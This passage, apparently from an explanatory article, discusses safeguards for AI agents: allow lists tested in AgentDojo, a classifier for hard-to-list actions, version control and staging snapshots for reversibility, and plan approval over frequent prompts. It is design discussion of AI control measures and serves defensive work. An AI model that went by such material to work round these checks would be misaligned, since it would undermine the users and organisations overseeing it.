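Anthropic's data count against constant questions, which are only one way to enforce an allow list. The AgentDojo experiments used strict task lists without asking users questions. An agent that lacked a function had to manage without it, and usually did. Users could come to dislike these lists too if they blocked too much ordinary work, and no study has yet followed them through months of daily use. But a user has less reason to abandon a list that rarely interrupts, and an organisation can enforce it outside the agent, where a tired user can't widen it with one click.

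The classifier is most useful for actions that are hard to list in advance and not too harmful if it gets them wrong. Where one mistake would be very serious, such as paying a stranger or wiping a customer database, it is better to withhold the function from tasks that don't need it. Actions that are easy to reverse may need neither safeguard. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files unchecked because version control, which keeps earlier copies, lets the user review and undo the changes. Rashidi describes a proposal to extend this to the whole file system by holding the agent's changes in a staging area and keeping snapshots to restore if something goes wrong.

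Agents will still need to ask users some questions. Users reject 3% of prompts but 39% of plans, which suggests that agents are more likely to get a considered answer if they ask rarely and about something that matters. With a plan, users make one decision about the whole job while they are thinking about what they want.
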